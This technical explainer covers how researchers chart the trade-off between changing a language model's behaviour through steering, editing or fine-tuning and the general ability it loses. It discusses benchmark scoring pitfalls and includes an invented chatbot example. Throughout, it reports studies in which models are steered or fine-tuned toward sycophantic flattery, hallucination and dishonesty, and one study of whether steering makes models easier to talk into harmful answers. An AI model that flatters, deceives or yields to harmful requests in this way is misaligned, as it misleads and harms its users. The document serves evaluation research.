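# Choosing axes for capability cost curves of model interventions

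## What a capability cost curve shows

A capability cost curve is a graph of how much general ability a language model loses as researchers change one of its behaviours. They might want the model to flatter its users less, or to correct a single fact it has wrong. The usual methods alter parts of the model that it also needs for other tasks, so a model that flatters less may also become worse at arithmetic. The horizontal axis, called the behaviour axis, measures how far the target behaviour has moved. The vertical axis, called the capability axis, measures how much ability the model has lost. Researchers use these curves to decide whether a way of controlling a model is worth the loss in ability.

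### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through one such step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising one word's logit lowers the probabilities of the others.

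The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next word turns out to be "all", the loss is 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text. (Perplexity, a common yardstick for language models, is the same average on a different scale.)

Training does this by adjusting the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network computes. The network uses the same weights for every prompt to compute activations, the intermediate numbers that vary with the text and lead to its logits. The network is a stack of layers, and at each token every layer adds to the activations it receives. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

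### Steering, editing and fine-tuning

An intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model that targets a particular behaviour or fact. Most interventions fall into three families.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a combination of neurons in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model wrote about the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours as a demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*.

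A more common recipe builds the direction from examples. In contrastive activation addition, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied to four models, the researcher collects pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Averaging the differences between their activations gives a steering vector **v**. At a chosen layer the activation **x** then becomes

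**x**′ = **x** + α**v**

where α is the strength. At zero the model is untouched, larger values push harder, and negative values push the other way.

Editing makes a small, computed change to chosen weights, usually to replace one fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table. The matrix takes in a key, which is a vector that represents the subject, and outputs a value, which is a vector that encodes information about the subject. ROME computes the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that leads the model to answer "Paris", and solves for the weight change that links the two while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On 10,000 test facts, editing raised the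 share of prompts on which the model gave the desired answer from 22.2% to 99.8%.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. It can update all the weights, or freeze them and train a small added set, as the adapter method LoRA does. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on text that displayed unwanted traits, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Expression of the traits rose from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100% after fine-tuning.

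Different as they look, these methods all end up altering activations. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write steering, LoRA and the fine-tuning of selected weights as one formula. A layer that turned its input **h** into **Wh** + **b** now computes

(**W** + *m*₁Δ**W**)**h** + (**b** + *m*₂Δ**b**)

Steering changes only **b**, LoRA changes only **W**, and fine-tuning can change both. The multipliers *m*₁ and *m*₂ scale these changes, so even a finished fine-tune can be applied at a series of strengths. Whether a given multiplier means the same thing for a steering vector and an adapter is a separate problem.

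Studies often include prompting as a comparison, which means adding an instruction such as "be concise" to the input without changing the network.

### A curve from five settings

Suppose a developer builds a steering vector to stop a chatbot from flattering people who show it their poems, and tests it at five strengths, from 0 (the unmodified model) to 4. At each strength, the chatbot evaluates 100 mediocre poems and takes a general-knowledge quiz. Its behaviour score is the number of poems it evaluates frankly, and its capability score is the percentage of quiz questions it answers correctly. The figures are invented and include no random variation.

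| Strength | Frank verdicts (of 100) | Gain | Quiz (% correct) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 15 | 69 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 35 | 68 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 67 | 3 |
| 4 | 62 | 42 | 58 | 12 |

Each row is an operating point, which is one setting of the intervention with its two results. The curve plots the gain against the points lost. The number beside each star is the strength.

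```
 quiz points lost
 12 |                                          *4
 11 |
 10 |
  9 |
  8 |
  7 |
  6 |
  5 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - budget
  4 |
  3 |                                                  *3
  2 |                                   *2
  1 |               *1
  0 |*0
    +------------------------------------------------------
     0         10        20        30        40        50
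                     gain in frank verdicts
```

The frontier consists of the operating points that no other point beats on both axes. Here, those are strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. Strength 4 is not on the frontier because strength 3 produces more frank verdicts and reduces capability less. Real steering vectors can overshoot in this way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that expression of the target trait rose to a peak at low to moderate values and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Trait expression presumably declined because incoherent text doesn't express much of anything.

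The dashed line is the capability budget, the largest loss the developer will accept. With a budget of five points, the best choice is strength 3. With a budget of two points, it would be strength 2, and with a budget of zero, the developer would leave the model unchanged.

Raj makes this choice with a formal procedure. For each behaviour and direction of steering, it picks the strength with the largest behavioural gain among those that keep the drop in score within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of MMLU (a broad exam-style test), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). The pessimistic end of the confidence interval must be within the limit on all three benchmarks. Raj then fixes the chosen strength and tests it on fresh questions.

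Some studies don't plot this curve directly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, plots the steering response and the change in MMLU accuracy as separate lines over the same range of steering strengths. Pairing the two values at each strength shows the trade-off.

### What people read off the curve

The most practical use of a capability cost curve is to decide whether to use an intervention at all. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that turns a plain-language request into a steering edit, on 14 behaviours such as being funny or concise. On Llama-8B, the smaller of their two models, it raised the behaviour score from 2.78 to 3.34 on a five-point scale, but accuracy on 171 MMLU questions fell from 64% to 46%. They concluded that such methods do not suit uses where task performance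 matters. Raj's results show how much such a decision depends on the allowed capability loss. When the limit was one point, the best permitted strength was zero (no steering) in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. When the limit was three points, it was zero in only one. On new questions, 40 of the remaining 55 settings kept their behavioural gain and stayed within the limit.

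Curves can also be used to rank methods. One way is to compare what each method achieves at the same capability cost. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) does this with coherence, a rating of how well the parts of a text fit together. On Llama-3.1-8B at a coherence of 80, a constant steering vector built from average differences reached a trait score of 49.8, while the paper's own method, which varies the strength from token to token, reached 99.1. At the coherence that prompting achieves, the ranking was the same, but the scores were lower, at 30.2 and 76.5.

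The alternative is to compare whole curves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 methods on two models, plotting the average of eleven side effects against how clearly the answers expressed a target concept. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting baseline without also causing worse average side effects.

A more ambitious interpretation is that if every gain in a behaviour comes with a large loss of ability, the two may share mechanisms inside the model. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. Certain weak steering vectors raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, which a merely indiscriminate disturbance would not do. But a steep curve can have other causes. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to strong steering moving activations outside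 the region the network learned to handle in training, whatever the target concept. In their experiments, the model's preference for the target concept grew with steering strength and then levelled off, while its ability to produce a usable answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions.

The prompting results of Sprejer and colleagues also support this. Steering Llama-8B to be "educational" cut its accuracy from 66% to 25%, but asking for the behaviours in the prompt did not reduce accuracy on average. They attribute most of the loss to the intervention method rather than the behaviours. The comparison is imperfect because prompting also changed behaviour less, but it does show that the slope of a cost curve depends on both the behaviour and the method. Finding out how closely the behaviour itself is tied to general ability requires testing several methods.

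### The same five settings on a different test

Suppose the developer of the poetry chatbot also gives it a set of arithmetic problems. The steering vector, the five strengths and the frank verdicts are the same as before.

| Strength | Gain in frank verdicts | Quiz points lost | Arithmetic (% correct) | Arithmetic points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 58 | 2 |
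| 2 | 35 | 2 | 51 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 12 | 22 | 38 |

With arithmetic on the capability axis, a developer willing to lose at most five points can go no further than strength 1, which gains 15 frank verdicts instead of the 50 possible with the quiz. The slope also changes, so that frankness looks tightly connected to the model's other abilities, whereas it looked almost separate from them on the quiz.

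The choice of capability test can even change which method ranks higher. Suppose a colleague has fine-tuned an adapter for the same purpose, and it gains 38 frank verdicts but loses 4 points on the quiz and 3 in arithmetic. If the quiz measures capability, steering at strength 3 beats the adapter on both axes. If arithmetic does, the adapter beats steering at strength 2 on both axes and is the best option within the budget. The rankings differ because the quiz has few sums in it, not because either test contains an error.

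Similarly, the frozen settings Raj chose under the three-point budget on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems not used in the selection. The GSM8K sample had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 individual conditions, so the average is weak evidence about any one setting. Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depended on which side effect they measured.

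A capability cost curve therefore depends on the measures chosen for its axes as well as on the intervention. Candidate measures include judges' ratings, broad benchmarks, perplexity and distance from the original model. The main questions are what each measure can miss, especially when an intervention damages only a few abilities, and how much a study's reported trade-off would change with different measures.

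## Measuring how much the behaviour changed

The poetry chatbot's behaviour score was a count of frank verdicts, which requires someone to tell frankness from flattery and assumes that every response contains a verdict. Many studies avoid both problems by offering the model fixed answers and recording which one it chooses. Others have the model write freely and use a second language model to grade the text. With either method, factors other than the target behaviour can change the score.

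### Probability in a forced choice

In a forced choice, the model gets a question with fixed answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. An item on sycophancy might describe a user's politics, ask for the model's opinion, and offer an answer that agrees with the user (A) and one that does not (B). Raj takes the logits of the matching and the opposing option, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻, and computes

π = exp(*z*⁺) / (exp(*z*⁺) + exp(*z*⁻))

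which is softmax applied to two tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The behaviour score is the average of π over all questions, and the gain is the score with steering minus the score without it. Over the 109 different nonzero settings that Raj selected, the gain on fresh questions averaged 0.124. Random directions of the same size gained almost nothing, so the shift came from the content of the steering vector and not just from the disturbance.

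The measure needs no judge, and it detects shifts too small to change the model's answer. But because π is A's share of the combined probability of A and B, it can rise even when the model has almost stopped giving either answer. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.60, so π is 0.33. Strong steering then reduces A to 0.02 and B to 0.01, and the other 0.97 goes to tokens that don't answer the question. This doubles π to 0.67, which would count as a behavioural gain on a cost curve. A study can catch this problem by reporting the combined probability of the two options alongside π.

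Steering can also act on an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target option relative to the option they steered away from. With the original letters, the shift was 4.63. When A meant "normal", B "expected" and C "taboo", the shift toward the old letters was still 3.07, while the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.97.

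Averaged over four models, the options' letters affected answers more than their meanings did in all five reassignments. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the meanings had more effect. Shuffling the letters at test time exposes a model's reliance on them. Raj's score is based on the meaning of each option rather than a fixed letter, which is the minimum requirement for a forced-choice score.

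### Counting the answers that change

It is simpler to count the questions on which the model picks the matching option. The count is easy to interpret, but it ignores any shift that stops short of changing the answer. If steering lowers the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.52 to 0.48 on one question and from 0.95 to 0.55 on another, only the first answer flips, although the second moved ten times as far. (On a log-odds scale the two shifts would compare differently again.)

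A raw count of answers that flipped ignores direction. If 20 of 100 answers stop being sycophantic and 15 others become sycophantic, 35 answers have flipped, but sycophancy has fallen by only 5 percentage points. The behaviour axis should show the 5-point fall, because the count of 35 measures how much the intervention disturbed the model.

### A lower bias score from fewer answers

When a test lets the model decline to answer, the score can improve because the model declines more often. The best-documented case is BBQ, a widely used test of social stereotypes. A typical question asks who has a good memory, a grandmother or a son, and offers "can't be determined" as a third option. The third option is correct in the ambiguous version, where the text gives no basis for choosing, but not in the disambiguated version, where the text shows which person is the answer.

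Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, showed that BBQ's score for ambiguous questions is a product:

ambiguous score = answer rate × (2 × preference − 1)

The answer rate is the share of questions on which the model names a person, and the preference is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A preference of 0.5 is balanced and gives a score of zero. The score includes the answer rate because BBQ multiplies by the error rate, and naming anyone is an error on an ambiguous question.

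Suppose a model names a person on 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 60 of those 80 answers. Its preference is 0.75 and its score is 0.8 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.40. After steering, it names a person on only 20 questions and follows the stereotype in 15. The preference is still 0.75, but the score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. Bias appears to have fallen by three quarters only because the model answers less often. A model that never answered would score a perfect zero. The disambiguated score is 2 × preference − 1 over the questions the model answers, so it is not scaled by how often the model answers.

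Li and colleagues used 28,824 BBQ items in 11 categories and five models of up to 7 billion parameters, two of which they tested on only some categories. They built a direction by contrasting stereotyped with non-stereotyped answers, then subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in only 8, and the average change was −0.020. Four of the categories, before and after steering, looked like this:

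| Category | Answer rate (ambiguous) | Ambiguous score | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Nationality | 0.913 → 0.872 | 0.112 → 0.011 | −0.013 → −0.040 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

Four of the 8 falls, including Nationality, are doubtful successes. Their scores started slightly below zero, a slight lean against the stereotype, and steering pushed them further down.

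Dividing an ambiguous score by its answer rate recovers the preference. In Religion, the stereotyped share of the model's answers rose from 54% to 57%, yet the score fell slightly because the model answered only 49% of the questions, down from 85%. At the old answer rate, the score would have risen to about 0.13. By the same calculation, the preference itself became more even-handed in the other ten categories, so fewer answers explain only part of the fall there. The two scores also cover different questions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement between them does not by itself prove that the answer rate is responsible.

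Questions on which declining is wrong give more direct evidence. Across six categories, steering flipped 23.1% of ambiguous items to the unknown option, but also 20.8% of disambiguated ones, whose text contains the answer. Religion and Gender identity account for 290 of the 312 wrong abstentions, so the 20.8% average describes none of the six categories well.

The confound occurs, but it usually accounts for little of the measured change. For 99 configurations (combinations of settings such as layer and strength), Li and colleagues split the change in the share of stereotyped answers into a part due to answering less and a part due to changed preference. The answer-rate part had a median share of 4%. It made up more than half of the total change in only 17% of configurations and exceeded the total in 11%. They describe their Qwen2.5-7B setting as a stress test. However, the configurations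 whose scores fell most also tended to suppress answering most, with a rank correlation of 0.64. A researcher who picks the configuration with the largest fall therefore has a greater than 17% chance of picking a confounded one.

Llama-3.2-3B shows the opposite pattern. Its ambiguous score fell in none of the six categories tested and its answer rate barely moved in five, but its disambiguated score fell in all six. A curve with the ambiguous score on its behaviour axis would have shown no effect. The fall in the disambiguated score may not have been an improvement, because in five of the six categories the score ended farther from zero than it began. In four of those five, a small lean toward the stereotype became a larger lean against it (in one, the score went from 0.083 to −0.381), and in the fifth, an existing lean against the stereotype grew.

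The size of the confound also depends on how a researcher scores options with several tokens. Li and colleagues averaged the log-probability over an option's tokens. Summing the log-probabilities instead puts long options at a disadvantage. On a sample of 600 questions, steering raised the share of unknown answers by 20.2 points with averaging and by 2.1 points with summing.

One of their disambiguated items shows what such an abstention can consist of. The question was "Who probably has an okay memory?", and steering lowered the average log-probability of all three options:

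| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| My son | −4.80 | −5.82 |
| My grandma | −4.80 | −7.75 |
| Can't be determined | −4.84 | −5.15 |

The model became less likely to write any of the three answers, including "Can't be determined". The forced choice still recorded an abstention, because the probability of that answer fell least and ended up highest.

A test without an option to decline, such as StereoSet, avoids this problem. StereoSet's third option is an unrelated sentence, and steering changed the share of meaningful answers by at most 0.016. Other failures are still possible. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and this did not show in the aggregate scores.

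Answer rate and preference can change separately in practice as well as in theory. Li and colleagues built a second direction from the gradients of the options' logits, which measure how each logit responds to small changes in the activations. On Qwen2.5-7B, this direction changed the answer rate by 0.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the standard direction, and shifted preference four times as far. It also did much less harm to MMLU accuracy and perplexity. On Llama, where there was little confound to remove, it made preference worse.

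### Free text and judge models

Free-text responses aren't limited to fixed options, but they have to be scored. Most studies have another language model, the judge, do this using a rubric. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested 50 behaviours this way, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 rate each response from 0 to 100, in separate calls, for how strongly it showed the trait, its coherence, and its relevance to the question.

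Steering got slightly higher trait scores than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower ones on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Steered responses were also rated less relevant and less coherent, averaging 44.0 and 49.3 over all trials, while prompted ones averaged around 80 and 88. These averages show that a judge can give a high trait score to text that strays from the question, but they pool all the behaviours, so we can't tell from them how much relevance was lost on personality traits.

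A trait score can also leave out responses. Bas and Novak treated an item as missing if there was a refusal or the judge put too little probability on a number. If strong steering produces more such items, the averages at high and low strengths come from different sets of responses. BBQ's preference is similarly based only on the questions the model still answers.

### AxBench's overall score

Since a trait score ignores the quality of the text, some researchers combine the two. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced the best-known combination. Their benchmark takes 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and asks each method to work a concept into a model's responses to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rates every response 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept (*C*), relevance to the instruction (*R*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean

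overall = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*R* + 1/*F*)

and is zero if any rating is zero.

The table below shows how this works for five invented settings, where every response at a given strength gets the same ratings. The last column is the loss on the quiz from the poetry example.

| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall | Quiz points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
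| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The harmonic mean is sensible for picking a setting. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to the unmodified model, which never mentions the concept, and 1.0 to strength 4, which produces text that ignores the instruction. The harmonic mean gives both zero and gives higher scores to the settings in between.

The overall score is misleading as a behaviour axis. The concept score doubles from strength 1 to strength 2, but the overall score stays at 1.5 because relevance drops. Strength 2 then seems to lose an extra quiz point with no gain in behaviour, so it falls off the frontier, whereas it stays on if the axis shows the concept score. From strength 2 to strength 3, the overall score falls as though the behaviour had weakened, when only fluency has changed. The quiz doesn't measure fluency or relevance, so losses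 in either move the point left on the behaviour axis instead of up on the capability cost axis. If the capability axis does include fluency or relevance, the same loss is counted twice.

Wu and colleagues mostly used the score for purposes it suits. They chose the best strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half. Averaged over two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored 0.894, the best steering method 0.543, and a plain vector of average differences 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of candidate features, scored 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought them close to LoRA's level by selecting and labelling the features differently.

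An overall score of 0.239 could mean that the concept hardly appeared, or that it appeared in text of little use. Yang and colleagues report the component ratings separately, and both explanations hold for the plain vector on the smaller Gemma model. At the strength with the best overall score, the vector raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. Yang and colleagues use the overall score to choose settings and to test how well the effects generalize and how much they depend on the training data, but on their cost curves they count relevance and fluency among the side effects.

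The token-by-token steering from *Steer Like the LLM* outperforms prompting on AxBench's overall score, but it also loses more relevance when the scores are separated. In Yang and colleagues' figures for the smaller model, steering raised the concept rating by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting, and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11. Whether the stronger effect is worth four times the loss depends on the application, but the overall score weighs the two by the same formula in every case.

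### Do forced-choice results carry over to free text?

A forced choice usually comes down to one token, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in actual use has to hold over a whole response. Gao and colleagues compared multiple choice with free text, using published steering vectors for three behaviours on two Llama-2 chat models. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score a lot but produced no clear change in free text (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the judged free-text score rose by 1.11. The scales and strengths differ between the formats, so the effect sizes are not comparable, but the conclusions disagree for two of the three behaviours. Raj's free-text check of three behaviours also gave uneven results.

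Rankings of methods may carry over better from forced-choice to free-text tests. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the answer options, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The vector of average differences did best on most datasets in both formats. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because a method can be the best in both formats even if its effect on a particular behaviour disappears in one. Forced-choice scores are therefore better evidence about which method to use than about where its points lie on a free-text cost curve. Bas and Novak's survey covers far more behaviours than either study, but it has no forced-choice arm, so it cannot test the link between the two formats.

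The judge is a source of error in free-text scores. Gao and colleagues took the median of three judges' scores and found a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses. According to Yang and colleagues, the ratings from AxBench's judge correlated at only 0.58 with those of five people who each scored 30 responses, but the people's ratings correlated at only 0.57 with one another. The judge was therefore about as good as another human rater on a task where human raters often disagree.

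Disagreement of that kind matters less when a study averages over hundreds of concepts, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias in the judge. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may score a caricature of a trait higher than a subtle, realistic display of it. This bias would probably grow with steering strength, since strong steering tends to produce exaggerated text. The cost curve would then overstate how much the last few increases in strength change the behaviour.

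Because the two formats fail in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a better score on either. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) used a judge for its main results, then ran a two-option test without a judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its steering method also beat the unsteered model on this test, so at least the improvement did not depend on a judge's preferences.

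### What to keep off the behaviour axis

The poetry chatbot gave 70 frank verdicts in 100 responses at strength 3 and 62 at strength 4. Suppose that every response at strength 3 was readable, but 25 of the 38 responses that were not frank at strength 4 were gibberish. Then 83% of the 75 readable verdicts at strength 4 were frank, up from 70% at strength 3. The model was still becoming less inclined to flatter, but the count fell because the model had partly lost the ability to give a verdict. The count mixes these two changes, so the 83% belongs on the behaviour axis and the 25 unreadable responses belong on the capability axis.

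A behaviour score should not depend on whether the model answers, whether the answer is fluent and relevant, or which letter or position the answer has. Dropping the failed responses is not quite enough, because those that remain may not be typical. For example, the chatbot might have stayed readable mainly on the worst poems, about which it is easy to be frank. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the disambiguated bias score seemed to worsen from 0.029 to 0.115. When they reweighted the question templates to match the mix the model had originally answered, the second figure fell to 0.068, so more than half of the apparent change had come from a different mix of questions. A study can limit this problem by comparing the same items before and after the intervention and reporting how many dropped out.

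The target behaviour determines what counts as a failure. If the aim is to make a model decline dangerous requests, only refusals of harmless requests count as failures. Some targets overlap with the capability test. A model steered toward inventing facts will do worse on a general-knowledge quiz because the steering worked, and this effect can't be told apart from damage using the quiz score. For that target, the capability axis needs tasks that do not depend on recalling facts, such as arithmetic.

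## Broad benchmarks and the smallest loss they can detect

The quiz in the poetry example represented a broad benchmark, a large set of questions from many fields that yields one overall score. Many steering studies use MMLU for this purpose. Whether an MMLU score can reveal a loss depends on how researchers score the answers, how far above chance the model scores before the intervention, and how many questions they ask.

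### What MMLU contains

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test the knowledge models pick up from their training text. Its 57 subjects include elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources, such as practice material for graduate admissions and medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, and each subject has at least 100 test questions. The commonly used test set has 14,042 questions (the original paper gives 14,079).

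The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and the three smaller ones scored about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Most open models in recent steering studies score between 55% and 85% before steering.

The subjects have different numbers of questions. According to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), 4,705 of the 14,042 questions are in the humanities and 3,018 are in science, technology and mathematics. Accuracy over all questions therefore gives the humanities more weight. A study that draws the same number of questions from every subject measures a slightly different average. Either average can hide a large loss in a single subject.

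### Scoring by letter, by text and by generated answer

In the original method, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D is most probable counts as the model's answer. This method needs only one forward pass per question, and repeating the test gives the same result. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used it on 2,000 questions.

The alternative is to let the model write and have a program search the text for an answer letter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) allowed up to 32 tokens per answer on 570 questions from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with corrected annotations, and counted unreadable answers as wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) ran the full test with a limit of 16 tokens. Most of the responses without a readable letter were wordy answers cut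 off by the limit. Under such a limit, an intervention that only makes a model wordier will appear to have damaged its knowledge.

Letter scoring has the opposite weakness: it can miss a model that no longer writes usable text. Like a forced-choice behaviour score, it ignores probability that moves to other tokens. If strong steering cuts the correct letter from 0.70 to 0.004 and leaves the other three at 0.002 or less, the answer still counts as correct, although the model would write one of the four letters at most 1% of the time. Letter scoring also stops after one token, so a model could choose the right letter and then repeat one phrase forever without losing a point. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, the steering acted only on the last token of the prompt, so its MMLU results show the effect of a single steered step and give little information about a response with several hundred steered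 tokens.

Letter scoring also depends on the model's ability to match an answer to its letter, which is separate from knowledge. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested three models from the Chinchilla family. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance on MMLU only when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' text instead of their letters. It also failed an artificial test that required only picking the letter next to a given word. An intervention that damages this ability will lower the MMLU score even if the model has forgotten nothing. Steering carries this risk because Gao and colleagues found that some steering vectors act partly on the letters themselves.

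Scoring the same questions by letter and by generated answer helps locate the damage. If the letter score stays the same and the generated score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but has trouble producing an answer.

### The guessing floor and the ceiling

Random guessing gives 25%. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the letters, so a model that always gives the same letter scores between 22.9% (for A) and 26.9% (for D).

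Guessing also shrinks the losses that a test shows. As a rough model, suppose that a language model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A model that scores 70% can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. If it loses the ability to answer a tenth of those, *k* falls by 6 points but accuracy falls by only 4.5, because some of its guesses on the lost questions are correct. A model that scores 30% can answer less than 7% of the questions without guessing, and losing all of them would lower its accuracy by only 5 points.

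Two studies from 2026 include models that scored near chance before steering, so their flat scores under steering aren't evidence that they kept their abilities. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an MMLU score of 22.0% for Gemma 7B both without steering and in all six steered settings. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, did change slightly, so the steering had some effect. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 26.45% and moved by less than a point in the main steering range. The paper counts it among nine models that lost less than a point. But the base version of the same model scored 76.25%, so the tuned version's low score probably comes from how it responds to the prompt.

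A model that scores near the ceiling, at 90% for example, has plenty of room to fall, but its score may not reflect damage if it answers many questions by a wide margin. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays correct and the score does not change. All 49 models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* answered the same 1,032 MMLU questions correctly, and such easy questions are likely to detect only severe damage. A score near the ceiling also leaves little room for improvement, and errors in the answer key, which MMLU-Redux tries to correct, put the real ceiling somewhat below 100%.

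One remedy is a harder test. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* added 200 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but a test that small has a large sampling error. Another remedy is to use the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because it reduces random variation. A fall in that probability from 0.99 to 0.60 would then lower the score. The drawback is that a model can lose points by becoming less confident, without getting any more answers wrong.

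### What steering studies found

The largest losses come from the Auto Steer tests by Sprejer and colleagues. Their headline figures compare steering with prompting and show falls from 66% to 46% on Llama-8B and from 87% to 73% on Llama-70B. Measured against the same models with no instruction or steering, the loss was 17.8 points on Llama-8B and 12.1 on Llama-70B.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing performance as virtually unchanged after steering. They were studying whether steering makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, and used MMLU to rule out a general loss of ability as the explanation. They steered six models toward and away from three behaviours, and 28 of the 36 MMLU scores moved by less than 5 points.

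That description fits some of the models better than others. Llama-2 7B lost points in all six settings, by 6.0 on average and 8.5 at most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead rose from 46.1% to as much as 58.4%. This gain is unlikely to reflect new knowledge of subjects like history or law, since the steering vector was for "self-awareness". *Tracing Moral Foundations* reports 70.4% for the same model without steering, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring in the first study lowered its score substantially and that steering changed the way it answered. On TriviaQA, the results for all four Qwen models are identical to one decimal place in every setting, which raises the question of whether steering was active in that test.

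*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares three methods for steering Llama-3.3-70B back toward honesty or compassion after a system prompt has made it dishonest or dismissive. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, which a classifier learns from good and bad examples. The "target" method moves these tokens to a fixed position on the good side. The "mirror" method reflects them across the boundary, so a token that is only slightly on the wrong side barely moves.

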